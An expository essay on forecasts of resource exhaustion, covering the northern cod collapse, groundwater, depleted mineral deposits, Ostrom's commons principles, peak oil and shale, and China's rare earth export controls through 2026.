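Early in 1989, the department's scientists advised cutting the quota by half. The minister cut it from 266,000 to 235,000 tonnes and asked Harris to investigate. Harris reported in February 1990 that fishing mortality since 1977 had been at least double the target and that continued catches at the recent level would cause a serious decline. His panel correctly forecast the decline but underestimated its speed, as it saw no immediate threat to the stock's survival. The quota for 1991 was still 190,000 tonnes.

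On 2 July 1992 the fisheries minister, John Crosbie, closed the cod fishery for what he said would be two years. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador estimates that the spawning stock had fallen from 1.6 million tonnes in 1962 to about 100,000 tonnes. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992* says the closure affected about 40,000 fishers and related workers, nearly 30,000 of whom lost jobs in Newfoundland and Labrador. VOCM (2019), a local radio station, counts just over 19,000 jobs directly affected.

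Scientists still disagree about the last few years of the collapse. Hutchings concluded that overfishing was the only significant cause. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997), in *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, found no shortage of young cod entering the fishery, and calculated that they would almost certainly have detected a 20 percent drop. But Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000), in *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)*, found that many cod had moved south in the early 1990s, including from places where nobody fished.

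Fisheries and Oceans Canada now estimates that natural mortality peaked at a rate of 2.5 around 1992–94, which would kill more than 90 percent of the older cod in a year. The sea was extremely cold, and capelin, the small fish that cod eat, had collapsed in 1991. Some of these deaths may have been unreported catches, which can appear in the estimate as natural deaths. Cold and hunger may have killed most of the last cod, but fleets had been taking twice the planned share for over a decade, which left far fewer fish to survive a bad period.

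### The state of the stock in 2026

The closure was planned for two years but lasted 32, although limited inshore fishing continued for most of that time. Schijns and colleagues assume in their model that a stock below a quarter of its carrying capacity, K, grows more slowly than the logistic equation implies. They multiply growth by 4B/K, where B is the stock's biomass, so a stock at a tenth of K grows at only 40 percent of the logistic rate. Food was also short, since capelin have never returned to their old numbers.

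Canada reopened the commercial fishery in 2024. Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates the 2026 spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes, up from 338,000 two years earlier, and gives a 70 percent probability that it is in the "Healthy Zone". That label somewhat overstates the stock's health, because the department has lowered the thresholds for its zones as its estimates of the stock's potential have fallen. It warns that the stock's status has improved more than the weight of fish in the sea justifies. The department also left out tagging results since 2020 because they conflicted with its other data.

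The commercial quota for northern cod has risen from 18,000 tonnes in 2024 to 38,000 in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026, according to SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent* (2026). The conservation group Oceans North (2026) objected to the latest increase. Canada's fisheries department projects a 44 percent chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026 if people remove about 64,000 tonnes a year, compared with 21 percent if they remove none.

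Schijns and colleagues estimate that if Canada had stabilised fishing in the 1980s, it could have kept catching about 200,000 tonnes of cod a year, roughly seven times the 2025 catch. Fishing companies turned to crab and shrimp, which cod eat, as these became more plentiful. The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Minister Bragg Acknowledges 30th Anniversary of Cod Moratorium* (2022) valued the province's 2021 fishing season at over $1 billion. The industry found a substitute for cod, but many of the people who lost their work left fishing or the province.

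### Whales and groundwater

Whaling shows that a substitute may do little to protect a resource that anyone can harvest. Kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps from the 1860s, but in the twentieth century manufacturers bought whale oil for soap and margarine. By then, steam-powered boats with explosive harpoons could catch blue whales, which had been too fast for rowers. Whalers killed about 29,000 blue whales in the Antarctic season of 1930–31. Trevor Branch and colleagues estimated in 2004 that there had been about 239,000 Antarctic blue whales before whaling and about 360 by 1973. Governments set a yearly catch limit in 1946, but it was too high and covered several species together. Any fleet could fill it, so companies built faster boats to catch whales before their rivals did.

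Groundwater is similar when neighbouring farmers pump from the same aquifer, a layer of rock or gravel that holds water. A farmer usually pays for the pump and the energy but not for the water, and some of the water one farmer saves is available to the next. The High Plains aquifer, most of which is the Ogallala formation, lies under parts of eight American states. The Geological Survey estimates that it lost about 286 million acre-feet between about 1950 and 2019, or 9 percent of its water. (An acre-foot covers an acre one foot deep.)

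The overall average understates the shortage in some places, since the water level has hardly changed in Nebraska but has dropped by more than 40 feet on average in Texas. In western Kansas, David Steward and colleagues estimated in 2013 that farmers had already pumped out 30 percent of the water and would use another 39 percent within fifty years if they continued as before. Rain replaced only about 15 percent of what they pumped. Many wells will become useless for irrigation long before the aquifer is dry, because water flows into a well too slowly when the remaining layer is thin.

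### Two deposits that miners worked out

A single mineral deposit can run out even when somebody owns it. Since 1886, aluminium smelters have relied on cryolite, a rare mineral that dissolves aluminium oxide at around 1,000 °C, about half the oxide's melting point. The only large deposit ever found was at Ivittuut in south-west Greenland, where miners extracted about 3.7 million tonnes of ore before mining ended in 1987. By then chemical companies were making cryolite from fluorspar, a common mineral, and most smelters used the synthetic product. World aluminium output has since more than quadrupled.

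Nauru, a Pacific island of 21 square kilometres, had some of the world's richest phosphate rock. Mining began in 1907, and for decades the commissioners who ran the mining for Britain, Australia and New Zealand sold the phosphate to those countries' farmers below the world price. By the early 2000s the main deposits were nearly exhausted, and mining had stripped about four-fifths of the island. Farmers bought phosphate from elsewhere, but Nauru had lost most of the trust fund meant to replace its mining income. It had briefly been one of the richest countries per person, and it came to depend heavily on Australian payments for holding asylum seekers and on selling fishing rights.

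### Ostrom's reply

The biologist Garrett Hardin generalised the problem of open access in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), arguing that people who share a resource will ruin it unless a government coerces them or divides it into private property. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) reviewed the evidence since then and found that many communities had managed shared resources successfully. Hardin had treated all shared resources as open to everyone, but a village that shares a pasture may strictly limit who grazes animals there.

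The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied such communities in *Governing the Commons* (1990). She identified eight conditions common to those that lasted.

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it begins and ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people's duties match their benefits.
3. Most users can take part in changing the rules.
4. The users, or people answerable to them, check the resource and each other's behaviour.
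5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government lets them make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is large, small groups manage parts of it within a larger organisation.

One of her examples was the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred fishers drew lots each September for named fishing spots. Each boat moved one spot east every day until January, then one spot west every day, so everyone had a turn at the best spots. Enforcement took almost no effort, because fishers would notice anyone else in their assigned spot. The scheme shared out the fish and prevented fights, but it did not by itself limit the total catch.

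Northern cod met few of these conditions. The stock crossed the 200-mile line, and in 1986 European Community fleets reported catching about 100,000 tonnes beyond it, although the regional fisheries organisation had proposed 36,000. The organisation could not punish them. Inside the line, inshore fishers had little say in the rules. Ostrom's conditions are hardest to meet when users come from many countries and do not know each other, and open access also does the most damage in those cases.

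In 2013 irrigators in part of north-west Kansas agreed to cut groundwater pumping by about 20 percent over five years, and the state made their plan binding. Krystal Drysdale and Nathan Hendricks found that the irrigators cut pumping by 26 percent, mostly by putting less water on the same crops.

Governments have also restored stocks with quotas. Around 2007, fleets were catching perhaps 60,000 tonnes of bluefin tuna a year in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean, about twice the legal limit and four times what scientists advised. Governments cut the quota to 12,900 tonnes by 2011 and tightened inspections. By 2023, the stock had recovered enough for them to set a quota of more than 40,000 tonnes. Canada's control of its cod fishery after 1977 solved most of the problem Gordon had described, but its quotas failed because officials based them on a wrong estimate of the stock and were slow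 to lower them.

### What the accurate forecasts had in common

Forecasts of exhaustion have been most accurate for single stocks with known boundaries, such as a fish population, the water under a few counties or one body of ore. Exploration could add little to these stocks, whereas forecasters of world coal or copper had to guess how much was still undiscovered. People were also removing the resource faster than nature replaced it, and forecasters could often measure this directly. Huxley's comparison of the catch with the stock was a good test, but it failed for cod because nobody repeated it accurately once trawlers had replaced hooks and small nets.

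The people taking the living stocks and the groundwater also gained little by holding back, so a higher price or a better machine sped up depletion. The cryolite at Ivittuut did have an owner, but a higher price could not increase the amount in the ground.

Even the accurate forecasts usually predicted the depletion of a stock correctly, but not its effect on the industries that used it. Smelters kept making aluminium and farmers kept buying phosphate. The lasting harm was to the animals and to places such as Nauru and the Newfoundland fishing villages, whose people had depended on one resource and could not replace it by buying from elsewhere.

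## World peak oil forecasts and the shale boom

The best-known forecast of a world oil peak appeared in *Scientific American* in March 1998, when oil was cheap and getting cheaper. In *The End of Cheap Oil*, Campbell and Laherrère (1998) predicted that world conventional oil production would begin to decline before 2010. Both men had worked in the oil industry for more than forty years, and they used a refined version of Hubbert's method with much better data. Campbell proposed the term "peak oil" soon afterwards, and a movement grew around it.

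Conventional oil flows to a well through porous rock, while unconventional oil needs special methods of extraction or refining. Unconventional oil includes Venezuela's extra-heavy oil, Canada's oil sands, oil shale, and tight oil, the liquid oil in dense rock that most people call shale oil. No standard definition separates conventional from unconventional oil, and Campbell (2008) admitted in *Looking back 10 years* that the article had not stressed this problem.

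### The 1998 forecast

Campbell and Laherrère worked from a private database of about 18,000 oil fields because published reserves mixed very different kinds of estimate. Engineers might give a field a 90 percent chance of yielding at least 700 million barrels and a 10 percent chance of yielding 2,500 million more. American companies had to report a number close to the cautious figure, while Soviet officials had reported one close to the hopeful figure. Campbell and Laherrère used a middle estimate, which a field is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. This gave world reserves of about 850 billion barrels at the end of 1996, compared with 1,019 billion in a standard published tally.

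Campbell and Laherrère thought most reserve growth was an illusion created by reporting practices. A cautious estimate will usually prove too low, so companies raise it as they learn more about the field. Campbell and Laherrère dated the extra barrels to the year of the field's discovery. On that basis, discoveries had peaked in the early 1960s and averaged about 7 billion barrels a year in the 1990s, while producers were extracting more than 23 billion. They concluded that people had already used 800 billion barrels of conventional oil and that about 1,000 billion were left to produce, including future discoveries.

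The energy economist Michael Lynch objected that companies have had less time to revise their estimates for recent fields, so recent discoveries look too small beside old ones. Upward and downward revisions to middle estimates should cancel out, avoiding this problem, but only if engineers have allowed for methods that nobody has invented yet.

Campbell and Laherrère expected output to fall once producers had extracted about half the total, or 900 billion barrels. Output was 23.6 billion barrels a year, and demand was growing by about 2 percent, so the world would reach that point in about four years. They thought higher prices might then curb demand and keep output flat for perhaps ten years.

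A larger total would not have delayed the peak for long. John Edwards of the University of Colorado estimated that 2,036 billion barrels were left, twice as much as Campbell and Laherrère thought. By the same arithmetic, the halfway point would come after 21 years instead of four, and Edwards predicted a peak in 2020.

Bentley and Smith's *World Oil Production Peak* collects forecasts made since 1972. The table lists seven of them. Campbell and Laherrère wrote the 1995 report for Petroconsultants, the Geneva company that owned the database.

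| Year of forecast | Forecaster | Predicted peak of conventional oil | Assumed total (billion barrels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Esso | Increasing scarcity from about 2000 | 2,100 |
| 1977 | Hubbert | 1995 | 2,000 |
| 1981 | World Bank | Plateau around 2000 | 1,900 |
| 1995 | Petroconsultants | 2005 | 1,800 |
| 1997 | Edwards | 2020 | 2,836 |
| 1998 | International Energy Agency | 2014 | 2,300 |
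| 2000 | U.S. Energy Information Administration | 2016 or 2037 | 3,003 |

The two dates in the last row assume the same total stock of oil. Output peaks in 2016 if it then declines by 2 percent a year, and in 2037 if producers keep raising it until then and it falls much more steeply afterwards. Nobody could know how steeply output would decline, but that assumption changed the forecast peak date as much as a very large error in the estimated stock would have.

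Bentley and Smith expected a peak between 2011 and 2020. They disagreed with economists who expected higher prices to increase supply, arguing that the price rises of the 1970s had only briefly interrupted the fall in discoveries. About 65 percent of reserves lay in some 500 giant fields, so they thought the small fields that become profitable at high prices would add little. They agreed that unconventional oil was plentiful but thought companies could not expand its production fast enough to replace conventional oil, and the evidence in 2003 supported that view.

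### The plateau and the price spike

World output of crude oil stopped growing in 2005 and stayed at about 73 to 75 million barrels a day for the next five years. British output had peaked in 1999 and Norwegian output in 2001, as Campbell and Laherrère had expected. The price of oil rose from about $13 a barrel in 1998 to over $100 early in 2008 and $147 that July. In 2010 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises oil-importing countries, judged that conventional crude output had probably peaked for good in 2006, at about 70 million barrels a day.

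Some forecasters made much more extreme predictions than Campbell. Vaclav Smil recalls in IEEE Spectrum that the geologist Kenneth Deffeyes put the world peak on Thanksgiving Day 2005, and that the engineer Richard Duncan expected declining oil output to return people to hunting and gathering.

The price spike was weaker evidence for a geological limit than it seemed. The economist James Hamilton (2009) attributed it mainly to strong demand, especially from China, while output stagnated. The stagnation was partly political. Saudi Arabia pumped less in 2007 than in 2005, and violence held down output in Iraq and Nigeria. When recession cut demand, the price dropped to about $40 by the end of 2008.

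One peak oil forecast led to a sequel to the Simon–Ehrlich wager. In 2005 Matthew Simmons, an investment banker who doubted Saudi reserves, bet that oil would average more than $200 a barrel in 2010, in 2005 dollars. The journalist John Tierney and Rita Simon, Julian Simon's widow, took the other side and won when the price averaged about $71.

### How companies get oil out of tight rock

Oil forms in fine-grained rock rich in organic matter. Some of it seeps upwards over millions of years until it collects in porous rock beneath rock it can't pass through, where conventional drillers look for it. Much of the rest stays where it formed or in dense layers nearby. The pores there are so small and poorly connected that almost no oil flows into an ordinary well.

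To extract this oil, a crew drills down a mile or two, then gradually turns the drill until it runs sideways along the oil-bearing layer, often for another two miles. In a layer 100 feet thick, a horizontal well can touch 10,000 feet of rock instead of the 100 feet a vertical well would touch. The crew then perforates the pipe and pumps in water, sand and chemicals at a pressure high enough to crack the rock. The sand holds the cracks open, and oil flows through them to the well.

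A shale well drains only the rock close to its cracks, so its output usually falls by more than half in the first year. Companies have to keep drilling new wells along the layer to maintain production.

Neither hydraulic fracturing nor horizontal drilling was new. Engineers first tried fracturing in Kansas in 1947, to get more gas from an ordinary field. After the 1973 oil embargo, the federal government paid for research on gas in shale, and in 1980 Congress created a tax credit for unconventional gas. Mitchell Energy, a Texas company, drilled its first well in the Barnett Shale in 1981 and lost money there for most of the next seventeen years. In 1998, the year *The End of Cheap Oil* appeared, its engineers found that a fluid made mostly of water worked better and cost much less than the thick gels they had been using. Devon Energy bought Mitchell in 2002 and combined the new fluid with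 horizontal drilling.

Many geologists doubted that the method would work for oil, which flows through small pores much less easily than gas. Companies showed that it worked in the Bakken formation of Montana and North Dakota between 2000 and 2006, then in the Eagle Ford and the Permian Basin of Texas. When a glut of shale gas pushed the gas price down after 2008, companies moved many of their rigs to oil.

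### Prices, credit and costs

The table shows American oil output. The figures for 1970 to 2018 come from Deming, converted into barrels a day. The last two come from the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026).

| Year | Million barrels a day | Billion barrels a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 9.6 | 3.5 |
| 2008 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
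| 2018 | 11.0 | 4.0 |
| 2025 | 13.7 | 5.0 |
| 2026 (September forecast) | 13.8 | 5.0 |

High prices started the boom. Oil cost around $100 a barrel for most of 2011 to 2014, and early tight oil wells would have lost money at the prices of the 1990s. Cheap credit sped it up. The Federal Reserve held interest rates near zero from the end of 2008 to the end of 2015, and investors seeking better returns lent freely to drillers. The consultancy Deloitte calculated in 2020 that American shale companies had spent about $300 billion more than they earned since 2010, so investors were in effect paying part of the cost of the oil.

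In November 2014, OPEC declined to make room for the new oil by cutting its output, and by early 2016 the price had fallen below $30. Many shale companies went bankrupt, and American output dipped. The survivors drilled longer wells, used more sand, and put several wells on one site so they could move rigs quickly. The Energy Information Administration found that an average onshore well cost 25 to 30 percent less in 2015 than in 2012. Some of this saving was temporary, because contractors with idle equipment had cut their rates.

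The productivity gains lasted longer. According to EIA's *U.S. crude oil production rose in 2025, setting new record* (2026), companies in the Lower 48 states used 5 percent fewer rigs and drilled 1 percent fewer wells in 2025 than in 2024, yet onshore output rose slightly. Oil averaged $65 a barrel that year, and executives in the two main parts of the Permian said they needed $61 to $62 to cover the cost of a new well. By then investors were demanding dividends instead of growth, so cheap credit cannot explain the records of recent years.

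### Was peak oil refuted?

Deming considers Hubbert's theory "effectively falsified" because American oil output passed its 1970 peak. Output in 2019 was more than six times what Hubbert's higher curve predicted for that year. Deming also cites the negative price of an oil futures contract on 20 April 2020 as irrefutable evidence of abundance. That argument is much weaker, because the price was a poor measure of how much oil was in the ground when the pandemic had cut demand and traders had run out of storage. The price was above $100 again two years later.

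Smil bases his verdict on world output, which was nearly 14 percent higher in 2018 than in 2005. By his count, it had set a record every year since 2005 except 2007 and 2009. His figures rose despite the plateau in crude oil because they include the liquids that producers separate from natural gas, and output of those liquids kept growing. On a broader measure that adds biofuels, the world produced about 106 million barrels a day in 2025, up from about 85 million in 2005. War in the Persian Gulf then interrupted the growth. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035* reports that the Gulf had lost 2.8 billion barrels of supply to the war by November 2026, an average of more than 10 million barrels a day.

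The forecast's defenders reply that Campbell and Laherrère wrote about conventional oil. In *Peak oil, 20 years later* (2019), the chemist Ugo Bardi called their predictions partly correct and thought their main mistake was to underestimate unconventional oil. But they did not underestimate the amount, since they expected producers to extract 700 billion barrels of it over sixty years, an average of 32 million barrels a day. American tight oil and Canadian oil sands together still yield less than half of that. They were wrong about which kind of unconventional oil would come first and how soon. They discussed heavy oil, oil sands and oil shale, which all need slow, costly projects, but did not mention tight oil, which a company can start producing within months of deciding to drill.

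Laherrère has also revised the forecast for conventional oil. In *How much oil remains for the world to produce?* (2022), he, Charles Hall and Roger Bentley put the total at 2,500 billion barrels and the peak at 2019. The total is 700 billion barrels higher than in 1998, an increase almost as large as the amount the world had used by then. Still, conventional output has grown very little since 2005, and that part of the prediction has held up better than its critics usually admit.

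A plateau in conventional output doesn't show that geology caused it. OPEC and its allies held back oil for much of the period after 2016 to support the price. Companies also had less reason to develop difficult conventional fields once they could drill for tight oil at $60 a barrel. Either a limit on supply or a loss of customers to a competitor can produce the same production curve, as with Pennsylvania's anthracite.

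The article's title has held up better than its predicted date. American crude averaged about $20 a barrel in the 1990s, or roughly $40 in 2025 money. In 2025 it averaged $65, despite ample supply. The world economy more than doubled between 1998 and 2025, so economies could bear the higher price.

### Decline rates

The strongest remaining argument for caution is that existing wells run down quickly. In 2025 the IEA reported, based on data from about 15,000 oil and gas fields, that output from a conventional oil field falls by an average of 5.6 percent a year after its peak, even with continued spending. The largest fields decline much more slowly than small ones, and onshore fields more slowly than deepwater ones.

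The agency also calculated that if companies stopped investing altogether, world oil output would drop by about 5.5 million barrels a day each year, compared with just under 4 million in 2010. The drop would be larger now mainly because the world gets more of its oil from shale and deep water. Tight oil and shale gas output would fall by more than 35 percent within twelve months. Since 2019, nearly 90 percent of the industry's spending on production has gone to offsetting declines rather than meeting growth in demand.

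American oil companies also have to replace declining output before production can grow. According to the EIA, wells drilled in 2025 produced 2.9 million barrels a day that year, out of 11.3 million from onshore wells in the lower 48 states. Older wells produced 8.3 million. Onshore output had been about 11.1 million in 2024, so output from existing wells fell by about a quarter in a year.

Fast decline is a reason to doubt that the boom can last for many decades, because companies drill the best sites first, but it does not show that the end is near. EnergyAI's *IEA World Energy Outlook 2025 (WEO-2025)*, a summary of the IEA's main annual report, puts American tight oil production at 9 million barrels a day in 2024, with about 220 billion barrels remaining. The remaining tight oil exceeds Hubbert's higher estimate for all the conventional oil the country would ever produce, though much of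 it may never be profitable.

Short-lived wells also let producers respond to prices sooner than large offshore fields do, but the response in 2026 was small at first. Oil averaged $84 a barrel through August, 29 percent more than in 2025, yet the EIA expected U.S. output for the year to rise by less than 1 percent. Two-thirds of the growth in the first half came from the Gulf of Mexico, where companies had begun the new projects years earlier. By November, U.S. output had passed 14 million barrels a day (Blum, 2026, *As attention spans move on from Iran and oil*). Shale can add hundreds of thousands of barrels a day within a year, which is too little to replace the 10 million that a war removes.

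### From peak supply to peak demand

Most forecasters who predict an oil peak today expect electric vehicles, more efficient engines and government policy to reduce demand while plenty of oil remains in the ground. Such a peak should lower the price rather than raise it, because the producers with the highest costs would lose their customers. According to EnergyAI, the IEA's 2025 outlook assumed a price of $106 a barrel in 2050 if governments adopted no new policies, and $25 if they cut net carbon emissions to zero by then.

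The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* has several scenarios, each with different assumptions about policy. Evans (2026), in Carbon Brief's *IEA*, explains that the current policies scenario counts only measures already in law or in force, while the stated policies scenario adds those that governments have firmly developed. Under stated policies, oil demand peaks by 2030 and is just over 101 million barrels a day in 2035. In a new case, importing countries react to the Gulf war by electrifying faster, and demand falls to 97 million in 2035 and 85 million in 2050, with electric vehicles alone displacing more than 11 million.

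Even the lower figure for 2035 would require a lot of drilling. If companies stopped investing, output would drop by about 5.5 million barrels a day each year, while demand in the new case falls by less than 1 million a year between 2035 and 2050. If companies cut their spending too early, there could be a shortage even as demand falls.

Forecasts of peak demand have moved about as much as forecasts of peak supply. In 2020 the oil company BP published two scenarios in which demand had already peaked in 2019, but demand later passed that level. The IEA's main scenario in 2021 showed demand levelling off in the mid-2030s. By 2023 the agency expected a peak before 2030, and all three of its 2024 scenarios showed one. Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025) reports that the agency then revived its current policies scenario, in which demand keeps rising to 113 million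 barrels a day in 2050. The 2025 outlook also raised the figure for 2035 demand in the stated policies scenario by 1.3 million barrels a day, according to S&P Global.

OPEC, whose members would lose most from a peak in oil demand, expects no peak before 2050. BNN Bloomberg's *OPEC sticks to robust oil demand outlook, sees no peak to 2050* (2026) reports that OPEC raised its long-term forecast slightly in June 2026, during the Gulf war. Its previous forecast for mid-century was 123 million barrels a day, 38 million more than in the IEA's new case, and almost none of that gap comes from disagreement about how much oil is in the ground.

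## Rare earths in 2010 and other shortages made by governments

In 2010, world reserves of rare earths, metals used in magnets, lamps and catalysts, equalled more than 800 years of output. The next year, buyers outside China were paying 10 to 45 times the 2009 price, depending on the element, because China mined almost all the supply and had cut its exports.

A government can create a shortage of something that is plentiful in the ground, as Arab oil exporters did in 1973. Officials can start or end such a shortage in a day, so estimates of how much remains in the ground don't help predict when they will do either. Depletion makes a resource more expensive everywhere, but an export limit makes it more expensive abroad and often cheaper at home. This price gap makes smuggling profitable and gives manufacturers a reason to move to the country that imposed the limit.

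### Common metals that are hard to separate

There are 17 rare earths, and the most plentiful, cerium, is about as common in the Earth's crust as copper. But they occur mixed in the same ores, and they are so alike chemically that refiners may have to repeat a separation step hundreds of times to purify one. Many of the ores also contain radioactive thorium, which makes the waste expensive to handle. Miners can't choose the proportions of rare earths in an ore, so to produce more dysprosium, which keeps magnets working at high temperatures, they usually have to produce other rare earths that may be hard to sell.

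Chinese output of rare earths rose from 16,000 tonnes in 1990 to 73,000 in 2000, while output elsewhere fell from 44,000 to 16,000, according to Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*. By 2009 China mined 98 percent of the world's supply. Cheap labour and lax environmental rules helped. Wang, Cook and Teixeira, in *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*, also point to a tax refund for exporters that began in 1985 and to shallow clay deposits in southern China. The clays are rich in the heavier rare earths, such as dysprosium and terbium, which small operators could extract on site with simple chemicals. Refineries in France and Japan shut down, as did the Mountain Pass mine in California, which had been the main source of rare earths until the mid-1980s.

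The Chinese government then began to keep more of the metals for its own manufacturers. It introduced export quotas in 1999 and lowered them every year from 2005. It also ended the tax refund in 2005 and added export duties in 2007. Even so, Alfaro and colleagues found few official reports or business discussions from before 2010 that treated China's near-monopoly as a danger.

### The quota and the fishing boat

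In July 2010, China cut its rare earth export quota for the second half of the year by 72 percent, citing illegal mining and pollution. The full-year quota was about 30,000 tons, 40 percent less than in 2009, according to Ifri, a French research institute.

On 7 September a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats near the Senkaku Islands, which both countries claim. Japan detained the captain and extended his detention on 19 September. From 21 September, Japanese companies reported that their rare earth shipments were no longer leaving China. Japan released the captain on 25 September, and Chinese customs offices began to clear some cargoes several days later, though delays continued into November.

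China denied that it had imposed an embargo, and some researchers doubt there was one. *Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan?* (2013) questioned the usual account, and sceptics argue that monthly customs figures show no clear interruption. Ifri pointed out at the time that exporters were quickly using up the year's quota, which could have reduced shipments without any order from Beijing.

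Wang and colleagues reply that monthly totals can hide a stoppage of a week or two and do not separate cheap cerium from the valuable heavier elements. When the Japanese government surveyed companies that September, all 31 that traded in rare earths reported obstacles. Industry observers had expected the quota to last until at least late October, and even exporters with plenty of quota left had stopped shipping. This evidence makes a deliberate stoppage very likely, but it is less clear who ordered it. China's commerce minister suggested that exporters might be acting out of patriotism.

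The stoppage explains little of the price rise, because prices kept climbing until the second half of 2011, long after shipments had resumed. The quota and the fear of further cuts mattered more. Terbium and europium, which were already expensive, rose about tenfold, while cheap cerium rose 45-fold. A quota measured in tons raises the prices of cheap elements by a larger multiple, because the right to export a kilogram adds the same amount to the price of each element. If that right is worth $100, an element that used to cost $4 a kilogram costs $104, or 26 times as much, while one that used to cost $400 costs only a quarter more. The expensive elements rose much more than that, which suggests that buyers were also hoarding. Many Japanese companies added to their stocks during the crisis when they could have drawn on them.

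### How buyers got round the shortage

Eugene Gholz, a political scientist who worked on industrial policy at the Pentagon during the crisis, reviewed it in 2014 for the Council on Foreign Relations. He concluded that China's market power had faded quickly, even though few countries have ever controlled so much of the supply of a material. Smugglers took rare earths out of China. Other exporters avoided the quota by mixing rare earths into simple alloys that it did not cover, until China extended it to some of these alloys in May 2011.

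Manufacturers also found ways to use less. In January 2011, General Motors filed a patent for a coating process that cut the dysprosium and terbium in magnets by at least 20 percent. That July, Skyworks Solutions patented a replacement for yttrium in microwave devices. Some glass makers switched from cerium to zirconium compounds for polishing, according to Ifri-CIGS (2012). Japan's rare earth imports fell from 28,500 tons in 2010 to 6,100 tons in a later six-month period, though part of the drop probably came from companies using up their stocks.

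New mines took longer. The Australian company Lynas had been developing Mount Weld in Western Australia since before the crisis, but its refinery in Malaysia only began production in 2013. Mountain Pass, under its new owner Molycorp, was also producing by then. Both operated below planned capacity.

Gholz and Hughes (2021) extended the argument in *Market structure and economic sanctions*. They treated the episode as a best case for sanctions and found that buyers' adjustments still kept the cost to Japan low.

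Alfaro and colleagues attribute lower prices mainly to China relaxing its restrictions, and less to new foreign producers and more efficient use. The timing does not fit this well, because prices began to fall in late 2011, more than three years before China abolished the quotas. In 2012 exporters used only about half of their quota, which falling demand and smuggling explain better than a change of policy does. The end of the quotas in 2015 may well have kept prices low afterwards.

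Their findings on innovation, though, support Gholz. Patents for replacing rare earths or using them more efficiently increased sharply outside China after 2010. Industries outside China that depended heavily on rare earths also increased their exports faster than other industries, while similar industries inside China, which had plenty of the metals, did not. In their model, new technology eventually offsets almost all the harm to other countries.

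The United States, Japan, the European Union and Canada challenged the quotas at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2012. China replied that it was conserving an exhaustible natural resource, which trade rules allow. A WTO panel ruled against China in 2014, finding that the quotas served industrial policy rather than conservation. Molycorp had borrowed heavily to rebuild Mountain Pass while prices were high, and it filed for bankruptcy in June 2015.

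### The licences of 2025

In April 2025, China responded to new American tariffs by requiring a licence for each export of seven rare earths and of magnets containing them. Human Progress, whose writers are generally optimistic about resources, cited 2010 as evidence that markets would soon weaken China's position. But factories began to halt production within weeks. Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week in May, and Suzuki suspended production of its Swift car in Japan. European parts makers reported that China had approved only about a quarter of their licence applications. The price of dysprosium roughly tripled in Europe but changed little inside China.

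A car contains so little of these metals that a tenfold price rise adds only modestly to its cost, so manufacturers hardly cut their use when the price jumps. But they cannot finish the car without the magnets made from these metals, and redesigning a motor to use less of them takes years. Toyota had reduced the dysprosium in its Prius by 2016, but it did not cut the neodymium in its magnets by a fifth until 2018.

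Gholz was therefore right about how buyers adjust over several years, but a government may need its leverage for only a few months. Wong and Jennings report in *China and Japan aren't talking. Will their rare earth trade go quiet?* that the controls helped bring about a truce in the trade war between China and the United States. China announced much broader controls in October 2025, then suspended them for a year after the two presidents met. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The table combines details from Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

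| Chinese control | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences, April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
| Wider controls, October 2025 | Five more rare earths, some refining technology, some battery and graphite materials, and foreign products made with Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on sales to the United States, December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military users |

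Wong and Jennings describe growing fears among Japanese companies of a broader ban in 2026, with relations between China and Japan again very poor.

### Why refining stayed in China

Mining spread beyond China after 2010. China's share of it has fallen from 98 percent to about 60 percent, but China still refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths. MP Materials, which reopened the Mountain Pass mine in 2018 with a Chinese company as a minority shareholder, sent most of its concentrated ore to China for refining until 2025.

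A refinery outside China is a kind of insurance, and few companies wanted to pay for it once the crisis had passed. Suppose a plant loses $20 million in an ordinary year, because Chinese refineries are cheaper, and earns $200 million in a crisis year. With one crisis every 15 years, it loses $80 million over that period. Carmakers as a group might cover that loss to keep their factories open, but any one that paid would protect its competitors too. The country that causes the crisis can also end it and push the price back down just as the new plant opens, as happened to Molycorp and its lenders. Research followed the same cycle, and the surge in patents was gone after 2015.

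A Japanese state agency and a trading company lent Lynas $250 million in 2011 and later eased the terms when prices fell. China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from 82 percent in 2010 to about 60 percent in recent years. The United States took a similar step in July 2025, when the Defense Department guaranteed MP Materials a minimum price for its main magnet metals that was nearly twice the market price. Wang and colleagues had called for such policies, arguing that governments must keep alternative producers in business even if this looks uneconomic. Taxpayers bear the cost for as long as Chinese refineries are cheaper.

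### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Before the war on Iran began in February 2026, about 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. By May the flow had fallen to 9.6 million, according to World Oil's *IEA cuts 2026 oil demand outlook as Hormuz reopening nears* (2026). The oil was still there, but tankers could not safely carry it out. North Sea crude rose above $120 a barrel in April.

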